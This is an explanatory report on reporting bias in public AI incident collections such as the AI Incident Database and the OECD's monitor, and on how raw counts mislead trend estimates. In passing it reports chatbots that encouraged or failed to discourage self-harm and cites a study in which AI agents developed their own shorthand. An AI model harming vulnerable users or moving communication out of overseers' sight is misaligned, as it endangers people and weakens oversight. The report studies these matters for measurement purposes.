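# Reporting bias in AI incident collections and how to correct for it when estimating trends

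## What AI incident collections count, and what a count leaves out

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm or near harm, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian or police arresting an innocent man after a facial recognition system picks him out. Since 2019, several groups have kept public collections of these incidents, partly modeled on the accident records that helped make flying safe. Hardly any laws yet require companies to tell the public about AI incidents, so the collections depend mostly on journalists. Researchers, officials and reporters nevertheless use the yearly totals, which keep rising, to gauge how much harm AI does.

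A collection's total may rise because AI is causing more harm, because newspapers are covering the subject more, or because volunteers have more time to submit what they read. The chance that a harmful event ends up in a given collection is its recording probability, and reporting bias means differences in that chance between kinds of harm, companies, places or periods. Nobody has measured the recording probability for AI harm in general, so changes in the counts over time are hard to interpret.

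### Who collects, and what they count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, an American non-profit. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident that isn't already in the database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to answer: whether there was a specific event; whether they can identify an AI system; whether the system helped to cause the harm, meaning that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it; whether there was real harm, or a near miss that something outside the system averted; and whether at least one source supports the essential facts. The harm need not be severe. A court filing that lawyers had to correct can qualify, but a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually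 cannot. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID. Most submissions were news articles, with some academic articles, legal filings and social media posts.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) works without human contributors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property,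 communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

On 5 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined, roughly 950 more than at the end of October. Hazards make up a large part of any such total. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, 5,312 of 14,530 entries (37%) were hazards. Hazards from early December 2026 included a speech on catastrophic risks by the head of MI6, an investor's warning of human extinction and Tesla's plans for its robotaxi.

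The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository has a wider scope. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, and it remains independent of government and industry. Members of the public can propose cases through AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. The organisers ask especially for cases of demonstrable harm and cases where a system's opacity fed a controversy or backlash. A controversy can therefore be included even if nobody can show that the system caused harm.

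*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and definitions disagree even about ordinary cases. In December 2026, AIM added an entry about a fraudster in Taiwan who sent an 81-year-old man AI-generated photographs and asked for money for a funeral. Bank staff and police intervened before he lost anything. Atherton and McGregor would count this as an incident because an outsider prevented the damage. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, but AIM's software still classified the case as an incident.

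Incidents vary even more in size. AIM counts one incident for a South Korean pupil who cheated in school exams with a hidden camera and AI, and one for AI-assisted fraud across all of Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year.

### The rising totals

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The annual total had stayed below 100 until 2022. AIM's monthly count of incidents, which excludes hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. Stanford HAI describes a consistent and sharp increase in both collections, and is careful to specify that these are *reported* incidents.

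*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with the claim that AI systems have increasingly been implicated in harmful events as a result of wide deployment. It supports this with the number of incidents added to the AIID since the start of 2025. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, names central banks and intergovernmental organisations among those who rely on AIID data.

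The AIID's yearly intake was 1.55 times as high in 2025 as in 2024, a rise too large for chance to explain. If incidents arrived independently of one another, the true ratio would be between about 1.3 and 1.8. Both annual figures will change as editors add incidents to past years. Something certainly grew between 2024 and 2025, but it is hard to say what.

The people who run the collections are more cautious about what the counts show than many of their users. Daniel Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, thinks part of the increase reflects closer media scrutiny of AI (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). The OECD calls AIM a "media discourse monitor" and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to attract more coverage. That share is no better as a measure of harm, since more stories about product launches and stock prices would lower it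 even if harm had not fallen.

### Three factors in every count

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI, how often use leads to harm, and how readily someone observes and reports the harm. For a single kind of harm in a single period, the relation is a plain product:

**recorded count = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured in units such as miles driven, users or conversations. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Suppose a chatbot holds 10 million conversations in a year, one in 10,000 hurts somebody, and one in 100 of the harmful conversations is recorded in a collection. Then there were 1,000 harmful events, and the collection has ten of them.

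Comparing two years means dividing one such product by another, so the growth factor of the count equals the growth factors of exposure, the harm rate and the recording probability multiplied together. Under-reporting therefore distorts a trend only when the degree of under-reporting changes. If a collection catches one harmful event in 100 in both years, or one in 10,000 in both years, the recording probability has a growth factor of exactly 1 and drops out of the comparison. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a widely used chart of the AIID's totals, includes a note that the true number is probably higher because the database relies on media reports. That is surely right about the number of incidents in a given year, but it doesn't show whether the trend is distorted.

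A small change in how likely incidents are to be recorded can reverse the estimated trend in harm. The AIID's count rose from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55. Suppose exposure to AI grew by a factor of 1.4 over the year. If the likelihood of recording stayed constant, the harm rate rose by about 11% (1.55 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.11). If recording also became 1.25 times as likely, because more reporters were covering AI or more people were submitting their stories, the harm rate fell by about 11% (1.55 ÷ (1.4 × 1.25) ≈ 0.89). The 1.4 and 1.25 are illustrative, and no one has established either figure for AI as a whole.

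| Assumed growth in exposure | Assumed growth in recording probability | Implied growth in total harm | Implied change in harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.00 | 1.55 | up about 11% |
| 1.4 | 1.11 | 1.40 | none |
| 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.24 | down about 11% |

The middle row gives the break-even point. Under this assumption about exposure, an analyst claiming that AI became more dangerous per use in 2025 has to rule out an 11% increase in the chance that an incident was recorded. That is hard to do with a collection that relies on volunteers and the press. The claim that total harm rose is more robust, because it holds unless incidents became at least 1.55 times as likely to be recorded.

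The product holds for one kind of harm at a time, but yearly totals add up many kinds. This can create a false trend in a second way, even if the recording probability for each kind of harm stays the same. Suppose a collection records 10% of sudden, dramatic events and 0.1% of slow, quiet ones. In the first year there are 1,000 dramatic events and 100,000 quiet ones, and the collection records 100 of each, for a total of 200. In the second year dramatic events double to 2,000 and quiet ones halve to 50,000, so the collection records 200 and 50, for a total of 250. Its count has risen by a quarter while the number of harmful events has fallen by almost half. The average recording probability rose because dramatic events made up a larger share of all harmful events.

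The mix of harms in the AIID has been shifting. Booth describes an analysis that used a language model to sort the database's incidents by type of risk. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots rose. Reports of malicious use, chiefly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. The researchers had not fully validated their sorting tool, so the exact figures are uncertain, but changes that large mean the overall total does not measure the same thing from year to year.

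A collection can also hold several records of one event, or records of no particular event. Mengesha and colleagues found both in AIM, which includes trend pieces and general accounts of a danger alongside discrete cases. For such a collection, the last term of the product is better treated as the number of records per harmful event, which can in principle exceed 1.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

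Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public collection: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The probability that an event is included is therefore the product of its probabilities of passing each filter, given that it passed the earlier ones.

When a pensioner loses money to a fraudster who phones him using a clone of his daughter's voice, six things have to happen before an incident collection counts the case. The pensioner has to discover the fraud (detection). Somebody has to recognise that the voice was synthetic and not a good mimic's (attribution). A bank or a police station has to record the case and keep the file (recording). The file or the pensioner has to reach someone who will make the story public, which shame or a bank's lawyers may prevent (disclosure). A contributor then has to notice the article and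 submit it to the AIID, or Event Registry has to tag it as a story about AI (capture). Finally, the published account has to fit the collection's definition of an incident (scope).

Even if each of the six filters lets through half of the events that reach it, fewer than 2% of all events pass all six. Changes in the filters over time multiply in the same way, which matters more for trends. The factor of 1.25 in the example above looks like a large shift in reporting habits, but it requires only that each filter let through about 4% more of what reaches it than it did the year before. One filter going from 20% to 25% would have the same effect if the other five stayed fixed. Either change could go unnoticed by someone watching a single filter.

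Mengesha and colleagues then sort events by how likely they are to be included. The most likely are acute, dramatic and new, plainly involve AI, and happen to well-resourced, English-speaking people who complain. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral until the company issues a statement, and a self-driving car in a fatal collision that a regulator investigates. The middle group contains events that leave a record but face obstacles to becoming public, such as algorithmic bias that claimants pursue through the courts, incidents that academic surveys uncover instead of the media, and terrorism cases that governments keep quiet for national security reasons. In the least likely group is a credit-scoring model that marks down residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. None of the residents can afford to bring a case, no journalist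 writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

This ranking is a reasoned judgement. Mengesha and colleagues give no pass rates for the filters, so the gap between the top and the bottom could be tenfold or ten-thousandfold. The direction is hard to dispute, though, because nearly every stage makes slow and diffuse harm less likely to be recorded. Such harm doesn't happen at a particular moment, so there is nothing to detect on a given day. A refused loan looks to the applicant like any other, and the model's role shows up only in statistics over thousands of applicants, which the lender holds and has no reason to publish. A reporter who obtained those statistics would still have no victim or date to build a news story around.

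A harm that gets press coverage may still fall outside a collection's scope. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call the AIID's definition "eventy", and explain that submissions had built up in the review queue because they described risks without a qualifying event. In the current guide, Atherton and McGregor still tell editors that they should generally leave out aggregate claims that can't be traced to identifiable events, and file a study that reports only a pattern as an "issue", which does not enter the incident count. Without this rule the database would have no consistent unit, and the Brazilian fraud entry in AIM shows how including national patterns can distort a count. But the rule also means that even perfect journalism would not fix the AIID's coverage of gradual harm. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech,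 similarly told Booth that losses of privacy and the erosion of rights are hard to see in any single incident, yet add up to significant harm overall.

A trend in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is at best a trend in harms that occur as distinct events. It matches the trend in AI harm overall only if diffuse harms, which the database leaves out, grow at the same rate. Their absence would then lower the count without changing its growth rate, but the database's records can't be used to check whether the two rates are the same.

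### Waiting for reports and looking for cases

Epidemiologists distinguish passive reporting, in which a health authority waits for doctors to send in cases, from active search, in which it looks for cases in a defined set of clinics or records. Passive systems are cheap and cover a wide area, but the cases they collect depend on which doctors take the trouble to report. Active search costs more, but the authority knows which clinics or records it has checked, so finding no cases is evidence that cases there are rare or absent.

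The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects incidents mainly passively. Mengesha and colleagues learned from the database's correspondence with its contributors that most of them submit an incident after coming across an article about it. Some also set keyword alerts, run searches, or use language models and Google Translate to find stories in other languages. The balance between passive and active collection has varied over time. According to the database's account of its early data, collectors searched Google for chosen keywords and read the promising links on the first three pages of results. This variation matters for trends because a contributor who switches from casual reading to daily alerts immediately makes incidents more likely to be recorded, which raises the count even if no more incidents are occurring.

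AIM searches actively at only one filter, capture, where its software goes through the AI-related stories in a very large news feed every day. The earlier filters are still passive, so the feed contains only harms that somebody detected, blamed on AI, wrote down and told to a journalist who thought them worth a story. The OECD accepts that AIM's entries are likely to be only a subset of the incidents and hazards worldwide. To learn how much harm never becomes news, researchers have to search a population that journalists did not select, for instance by surveying a random sample of users or reading every case file in a court.

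### Total harm and harm per use

Even with a complete record, "more harm" could mean a higher total or a higher harm rate. The total is how many people AI hurt this year, and the rate is how dangerous each use was. Total harm is exposure multiplied by the harm rate. A government planning crisis services needs the total, while an engineer checking whether a new safeguard works needs the rate. When exposure grows fast, as it has for chatbots, the total can easily rise while the rate falls, as in the last row of the table above.

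Mengesha and colleagues describe a case in which they probably did. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where American users sought support. No public source has that number, so they estimated it from other figures. They estimated that the weekly American users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's figure that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They took the share of undesirable replies to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on OpenAI's published gradings of its models' replies in difficult conversations of this kind.

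Exposure tripled, from about 4 million such conversations in 2024 to about 12 million in 2025. The number with a harmful reply grew by only two-thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harm rate fell from 60% to about 33% of conversations.

The result relies heavily on figures from OpenAI, which graded its own models. The calculation extends those figures to competitors that have published nothing comparable, at a time when ChatGPT's share of users was shrinking. It also uses the same 0.15% for both years, so all the growth in exposure comes from growth in users. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. When they varied their inputs within rough margins of error, the harm rate fell as exposure rose in 59% of the simulated outcomes, both rose in 10%, and the rest were inconclusive.

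They also searched the two news-based collections for the same harm. The AIID had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, and AIM had eight and then 77. Much of AIM's increase consisted of duplicates and general articles about the danger; without them, AIM had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. These numbers are tiny and consist largely of deaths, injuries and lawsuits, whereas the estimate of 4 million is about chatbot replies, most of which no reporter could have known about. Still, the raw counts grew sixfold in the AIID and almost tenfold in AIM, while the estimate based on usage data shows total harm growing by two-thirds and harm per conversation falling by more than two-fifths.

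## How editors, contributors and software shape the record

Raw counts of chatbot harm grew much faster than the estimate based on usage, partly because of how people and software compile the two collections. The AIID relies on a small group of contributors. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. There were 123 named contributors, who sent 4,932 of the submissions, an average of 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934.

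A few people submit a large share of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that seven submitters accounted for 70% of the 657 incidents in the database on 5 May 2024. One of the seven is "Anonymous" (96 incidents), which could be any number of people, and another is AIAAIC (25), a separate incident collection. The other five are individuals who together submitted 341 incidents, just over half of the total. Daniel Atherton alone submitted 149, or 23%. Atherton, Khoa Lam and Kate Perkins, who are credited with co-writing a 2023 post about the editors' work for the database's blog, submitted 40% between them. Anyone may report an incident, but the editors find many themselves.

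With so few contributors, a change in one person's working hours can change the total. Someone who supplies 23% of the incidents could raise the count by 11%, the break-even figure in the earlier example, by submitting 50% more, provided nobody else would have submitted the same cases.

Something similar may have happened in 2022, when the AIID took in fewer reports than before. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the dip to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. Business students wrote the paper for a course, and it doesn't specify the limitation, so this explanation is an informed judgement rather than a finding. If it is right, the low count for 2022 also exaggerates the rise in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Analysts can investigate such cases using a day-by-day calendar of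 each contributor's submissions, linked from the AIID's *Apps and Summaries* page. If a rise in the count coincides with one contributor's busy month, it is weak evidence that harm increased.

### Date added and date of event

Each AIID incident has an ID number, which editors assign when they create the record, and an incident date, which is meant to show when the event happened. Counting incidents by the date their records were created produces a different trend line from counting them by incident date.

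Atherton publishes a list of the new IDs every three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers August to October 2025, and the editions of February, May and August 2026 cover the next three quarters. The latest edition, posted on 6 November 2026, covers August to October 2026. The AI Incident Database's front page showed Incident 1791 with the date 29 October, and the numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November, so the quarter brought roughly 173 new IDs or somewhat more.

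| Quarter | Incident IDs | New IDs |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August–October 2026 | from 1619 | about 173 or more |

Intake grew by at least 70% in a year, with nearly all of the growth in the last two quarters. But intake measures when editors added incidents, not when they happened. Of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, only 56 are dated to those months. Another 35 date from January to April 2026, 41 from 2025 and 12 from 2020 to 2024, and four have no date.

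Atherton explains that the batch includes incidents from older reporting and from deliberate searches, including one of the local press in Kosovo, and warns against using its clusters to measure how often harm occurred. Traces of such searches are visible in the incident numbering. Incidents 1537 to 1541 all concern robotaxis and range in date from February 2025 to January 2026. Incidents 1487 to 1491 all concern people who allegedly consulted or used ChatGPT before violent acts, and four of the five date from the first half of 2025.

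These searches can produce a convincing false trend. Atherton's roundups group the new IDs by theme, and the group for robots, vehicles and other physical systems grew from seven in February to April 2026 to 18 in May to July. Only four of the 18 are dated between May and July, so the increase is not evidence that accidents with such machines more than doubled.

Sorting incidents by event date solves that problem, but recent periods are then always incomplete. At the cutoff for the August roundup, the database held 56 incidents dated May to July 2026, so a chart drawn that day would have shown far less harm than a chart of the 148 new IDs. The quarter's count will rise as editors find more incidents, and it can fall only if they remove records.

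The date of an event is also partly an editorial choice. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event or, for an ongoing harm, the date it first occurred. If editors can't establish either, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then that of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of the main source. These rules can date an incident years before anyone could have recorded it. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added a romance scam in Taiwan whose organisers allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The scheme began in 2022, and prosecutors indicted 57 people in September 2026. Under these rules, it should add one incident to 2022 and none to later years, when most of the victims may have lost their money. Two incidents in the summer batch are dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder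 for an unknown day.

### Past years keep growing

Late additions change annual totals that researchers have already published. In the 2024 edition of its AI Index, Stanford HAI reported 123 AIID incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition reported 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than the year before, which implies that the 2023 total had risen by about a fifth, to about 149.

The comparison in the 2025 edition is therefore uneven, because editors had had a year longer to find incidents from 2023 than from 2024. Comparing the first published figure for each year, 123 for 2023 and 233 for 2024, is fairer and gives an increase of 89% instead of 56%.

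The 2026 edition again gives 233 for 2024. The AIID probably added some incidents from 2024 during 2025, so Stanford HAI may have carried the old figure forward. If so, its increase from 233 to 362 compares counts taken about equally long after each year ended. But the 2025 figure is already out of date, because the summer 2026 batch alone contains 41 incidents from that year, equal to 11% of the 362.

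Late additions hide growth by making the newest year look too low, while more effort by editors exaggerates growth by making recent years look too high. The two errors partly offset each other, by an unknown amount. Epidemiologists use past reporting delays to estimate how many reports are still to come, a method called nowcasting, but it works poorly when the delays depend on which old newspapers an editor decides to search.

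A search that turns up old incidents proves that the record was incomplete, since the articles were available all along, but it is much weaker evidence of how many incidents are still missing. Atherton could find only cases that some outlet had covered. Finding few of them might mean that few incidents had happened, that local reporters had ignored them, or that the search terms were poor.

### Changes to existing records

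Counts for a company or type of AI can change even when the number of incidents stays the same. Editors tag each incident with the developer, the organisation or person who used the system, the harmed parties and the systems involved. When two tags turn out to refer to the same company, an editor can merge them, and the software rewrites every record that used the discarded tag. Atherton and McGregor warn that merges and name changes can alter totals this way, and advise researchers to note the date of the copy of the data they used.

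Uneven tagging is harder to spot. Under the guide, editors should tag the systems involved in every new incident where the evidence allows, but they don't have to add tags to old ones. Many older records may therefore lack tags that similar incidents would receive today. As a result, a chart of incidents tagged "large language models" will tend to rise more steeply than the actual number of such incidents.

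The rules for separating one incident from another have also become more explicit. The second version of the guide, dated 1 October 2026, allows editors to keep one record for a campaign and another for a single event within it, if each is useful separately. For example, a network of deepfake advertisements and one victim's loss to it can count as two incidents. If editors use this option more than before, that alone will raise the total from late 2026. Editors may also reclassify or remove an incident when later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved.

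### How AIM turns news into entries

AIM's software doesn't depend on anyone's spare time. In November 2026 it added roughly 26 incidents and hazards a day, about 12 times the rate of the AIID, which created about two IDs a day. Relative to their size, the collections have grown at a similar pace. Between spring and mid-November 2026, the AIID went from 1,460 incidents to an ID number of 1828, an increase of about 25%. Over about the same period, AIM grew by about 30%, from 14,530 entries to the 18,935 that the OECD listed in November. This similarity is weak evidence that harm grew by a quarter or more, because the two collections probably draw on many of the same news stories, and much of the AIID's growth came from events that had happened earlier.

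AIM publishes a short machine-written explanation for its labels. One explanation on the OECD's site, about malicious code for attacking industrial control systems, distinguishes an incident from a potential risk and from a "complementary update", apparently a story that adds to something already known.

The sorting is sometimes obviously wrong. The OECD's *AI Uncovers Dozens of Counterfeit Monet and Renoir Paintings on eBay* (2024) describes a researcher who used AI to identify up to 40 probable forgeries. AIM lists the story among its incidents and hazards, even though the AI helped to expose a fraud that other people had committed. The machine-written explanation is based on what the use of the system "directly led to", as if detecting a harm were the same as causing it.

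Other entries describe no specific harm. In September 2026, AIM added a warning by China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats and a study by the start-up Emergence in which AI agents in a simulation developed their own shorthand. Policymakers may find both useful, but the number of such entries depends on how often officials give speeches and researchers publish studies. The AIID would normally classify such material as an issue or leave it out.

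A small error rate can distort the trend in a collection of this kind, because the software wrongly accepts more stories as AI news grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the software screens 1,000 AI-related events a day, 20 of them real incidents, and accepts all 20 plus 1% of the others. AIM then gains about 30 entries a day, ten of them wrong. If the volume of AI news doubles and the number of real incidents stays at 20, AIM gains about 40. The count rises by a third with no increase in harm and no change in the software's accuracy. The same problem affects any automated filter that screens a growing stream of mostly irrelevant news.

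### One event, several entries

AIM groups related articles within a rolling four-day window. Mengesha and colleagues point out that coverage of an incident often continues for months or years, so articles published more than four days apart may become separate entries. Suppose a robotaxi injures a cyclist on 1 March and a video of the crash appears on 3 March. A regulator opens an investigation on 20 March, and the cyclist sues in September. AIM could record three incidents. In the AIID, editors should attach all four stories to one record, because under their guide a lawsuit or an official response is a later stage of the same event.

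The window makes AIM's count depend on how long a story stays in the news. A death that leads to a court case and a parliamentary hearing may produce many entries, rather than the one it would get from a single story in the local paper. If lawsuits over AI become more common, the number of entries per event will rise too.

General articles about a type of harm, which Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, inflate the count further. Their search for chatbots and self-harm gives a rough idea of the combined effect. AIM had eight entries per individual case in 2024 and about 26 in 2025. With so few cases the exact ratio means little, but it clearly changed, and that distorts the trend.

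The AIID also has this problem. Of its 12 matching incidents for 2025, six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests and three were composites. Counting people instead of records made the problem worse. The estimated number of harmful events rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and two of the composites accounted for almost all of the increase. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

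Anyone can download the whole AIID and remove such records. AIM offers no bulk download and exports at most 100 results at a time, so an outside researcher would have to combine about 200 files to clean the full collection.

### How well language models classify incidents

Researchers also use language models to sort incidents already in a collection. Mengesha and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with panels of three and four people in identifying which AIID incidents involved injuries or damage from self-driving vehicles and which involved harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between two people was 0.56 for the vehicle incidents and 0.68 for the chatbot incidents, while agreement between the model and a person was 0.69 and 0.81.

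The model did worse on some component judgements. Its agreement with people on whether a vehicle incident involved the specified kind of harm was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people. The test was also very small, with one run of one model, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that one reviewer agreed with the model perfectly because the reviewer had seen its answers.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to chart every incident in the AIID by type and severity. *Time* magazine and others have used these charts to report on trends. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. The experts often disagreed with each other, with agreement of only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act. On severity, several models agreed with the experts' final joint verdict at least as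 well as the experts had first agreed with each other. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models did worse than chance.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions for the EU category, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classification schemes. But they developed and tested the new wording on the same ten incidents, and in most of the schemes a single incident shifts the score by ten percentage points. The result is encouraging for broad categories, such as whether an incident involves discrimination or a malicious user. Trends in severity are much less reliable, whether people or software assign the ratings, because the experts barely agreed on what counts as severe.

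Both studies started from incidents that AIID editors had already accepted. AIM's software has the harder task of picking incidents out of all AI news, and neither study measures how often the software wrongly includes stories like the one about forged paintings or misses real incidents.

Changing the model that classifies incidents can also change the labels on past incidents. When MIT's researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. They plan to reclassify every report in the AIID with an updated model and new instructions, and to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check the results. The new labels should be more reliable, but an analyst who combines earlier years from an old chart with the latest year from a new one could mistake the change of model for a change in harm.

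## How news attention affects which harms are recorded

The editors and software that compile incident collections can record little that journalists haven't covered. A harm is more likely to make the news if it is surprising or controversial, has a victim readers can picture, or fits a subject already in the headlines. This selection distorts the trend in one kind of harm only if reporters' interest in that harm changes over the period, as it often does.

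### What makes a harm newsworthy

The OECD's AIM entries for 24 November 2026 illustrate which kinds of harm get recorded. Jennie, a singer in the K-pop group BLACKPINK, had filed criminal complaints over sexualised deepfake videos. Fake accounts run with AI were spreading pro-Beijing disinformation four days before an election in Taiwan. In Naples, someone had forged bank transfers with AI to avoid paying municipal fines, a minor but unusual offence. A woman whose former colleague makes sexualised deepfakes of her may suffer as much as Jennie, but her case will probably reach a newspaper only if the police charge someone, and perhaps not even then.

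Journalists also need an event to report. Two other entries from that day exist because police forces made announcements, one in Canada about romance scams and one in China about ten cases of AI-generated fake news. AIM has a single entry for the ten Chinese cases, but might have had ten if the police had publicised them separately. Slow harms seldom produce such an event, so somebody has to create one by suing, publishing a study or calling a press conference.

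Coverage varies widely among the events that become news. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AIID held in March 2025. Incidents had about five reports on average, with a range of one to 58. They also found incidents that drew no formal response or public controversy where they had expected one, so the seriousness of a harm doesn't reliably predict the reaction to it.

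Contributors are more likely to come across an event that gets heavy coverage. Suppose, for illustration, that each article about an incident has a 5% chance of leading somebody to submit it, independently of the others. An incident with one article then has a 5% chance of entering the database, one with 20 articles has a 64% chance, and one with 58 has a 95% chance. If coverage of every incident doubles, the incident with one article becomes almost twice as likely to be included, while the one with 58 was nearly certain to be included already. Articles about the same event are hardly independent in practice, but changes in news attention should still distort counts of minor incidents more than counts of notorious ones.

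### Standing preferences and changing attention

Reporters may be 50 times as likely to cover a death caused by a robotaxi as a loan that a faulty model refused. If that preference stays the same from year to year, it cancels out when analysts compare periods, as any constant recording probability does.

Changes in news attention distort comparisons between years. Suppose chatbots seriously harm 1,000 people in each of two years. In the first year, newspapers report 1% of the cases. Then a bereaved family sues, reporters start looking for similar stories, and in the second year newspapers report 4%. The collection records 10 cases in the first year and 40 in the second, although the number of people harmed is the same. Drug regulators face the same problem when reports surge after publicity about a side effect.

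Mengesha and colleagues list "fashionable domains" among the things that make an incident likely to be recorded, and which domains are fashionable changes over time. Even a constant preference for novelty changes what gets covered, because the hundredth case of a harm is less novel than the first. A lawyer who cited court cases that a chatbot had invented made international news in 2023. Similar cases now get much notice only if they involve a prominent court or a large fine. If real cases double while each becomes half as likely to be reported, the count stays flat. Changes in attention can therefore hide real growth as well as create the appearance of it, so an analyst who assumes that news-based counts always exaggerate a rise will sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

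A running news story can also increase the number of recorded harms, because it makes cases reportable that would have been too small or too old the month before. The AIID may show this effect around Incident 1329, in which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, reportedly produced sexualised images of adults and minors in public replies in late December 2025. In Atherton's list for that quarter, two of the 75 incident IDs before 1329 concern fake sexual images of school pupils, compared with six of the 32 after it. All six cases are older than the Grok incident, and the oldest dates from October 2024. The publicity may have brought them to an editor's notice, or the editor may have planned a search on the subject anyway. Either way, a chart by date of entry would show a jump in such abuse in January 2026 that the dates of the events do not support.

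The effect of news attention probably differs by harm. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the bursts of coverage after a fatal self-driving crash as too brief to bias their series on those vehicles, but for deepfakes they control for Google search interest. The distinction is sensible, but they are assuming that the bursts are brief, and one crash can change how reporters treat minor collisions for years.

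### Comparing the news with independent records

To measure how selective the news is, researchers need a list of events that doesn't depend on the news. For protests in Washington, they have used police records of demonstration permits, which exist whether or not reporters cover the event. *Images of Protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared these records for 1982 and 1991 with coverage in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the news programmes of three television networks.

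The outlets covered only a small fraction of the demonstrations. The strongest predictors of coverage were the number of participants and whether the cause belonged to an issue the media were already following. Existing media interest in the issue affected television coverage more than newspaper coverage. The preference for large demonstrations is a standing one, while the effect of media interest reflects changing attention. Researchers observed this effect directly, using a record of the demonstrations that went uncovered.

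*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) similarly compared news-based data on violent events in the war in Afghanistan with the military's own records. Violence was more likely to appear in the news-based data if it happened in areas with mobile phone coverage. This is a serious problem for anyone using such data to test whether phones help insurgents organise, because phones also make attacks easier to report. The news-based data can therefore show more violence where phones arrive even if the number of attacks is the same.

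The figures from these studies don't apply to AI. People hold demonstrations to be noticed, and Washington is full of reporters, whereas a bank with a faulty credit model would prefer to keep it quiet. If the press misses most demonstrations in Washington, it very likely misses a larger share of AI harms, though this is an argument by analogy.

The mechanisms transfer better. The Washington result suggests that when an AI harm becomes a current issue, a given case becomes more likely to be reported, which distorts the trend. The Afghan result suggests that anything that makes evidence easier to obtain can also distort it. Chatbots often keep a written history of what they told a user, which a family can find after a death, a lawyer can quote in a complaint, and a reporter can use in an article. A job applicant rejected by a model usually has only the rejection. As more AI products keep such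 histories, the harms they cause will become easier to report, and recorded harms will increase faster than actual harms.

### Shares of coverage

Using proportions instead of counts is one way to account for the changing volume of news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's material into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rise over time, some decline, and others are intermittent.

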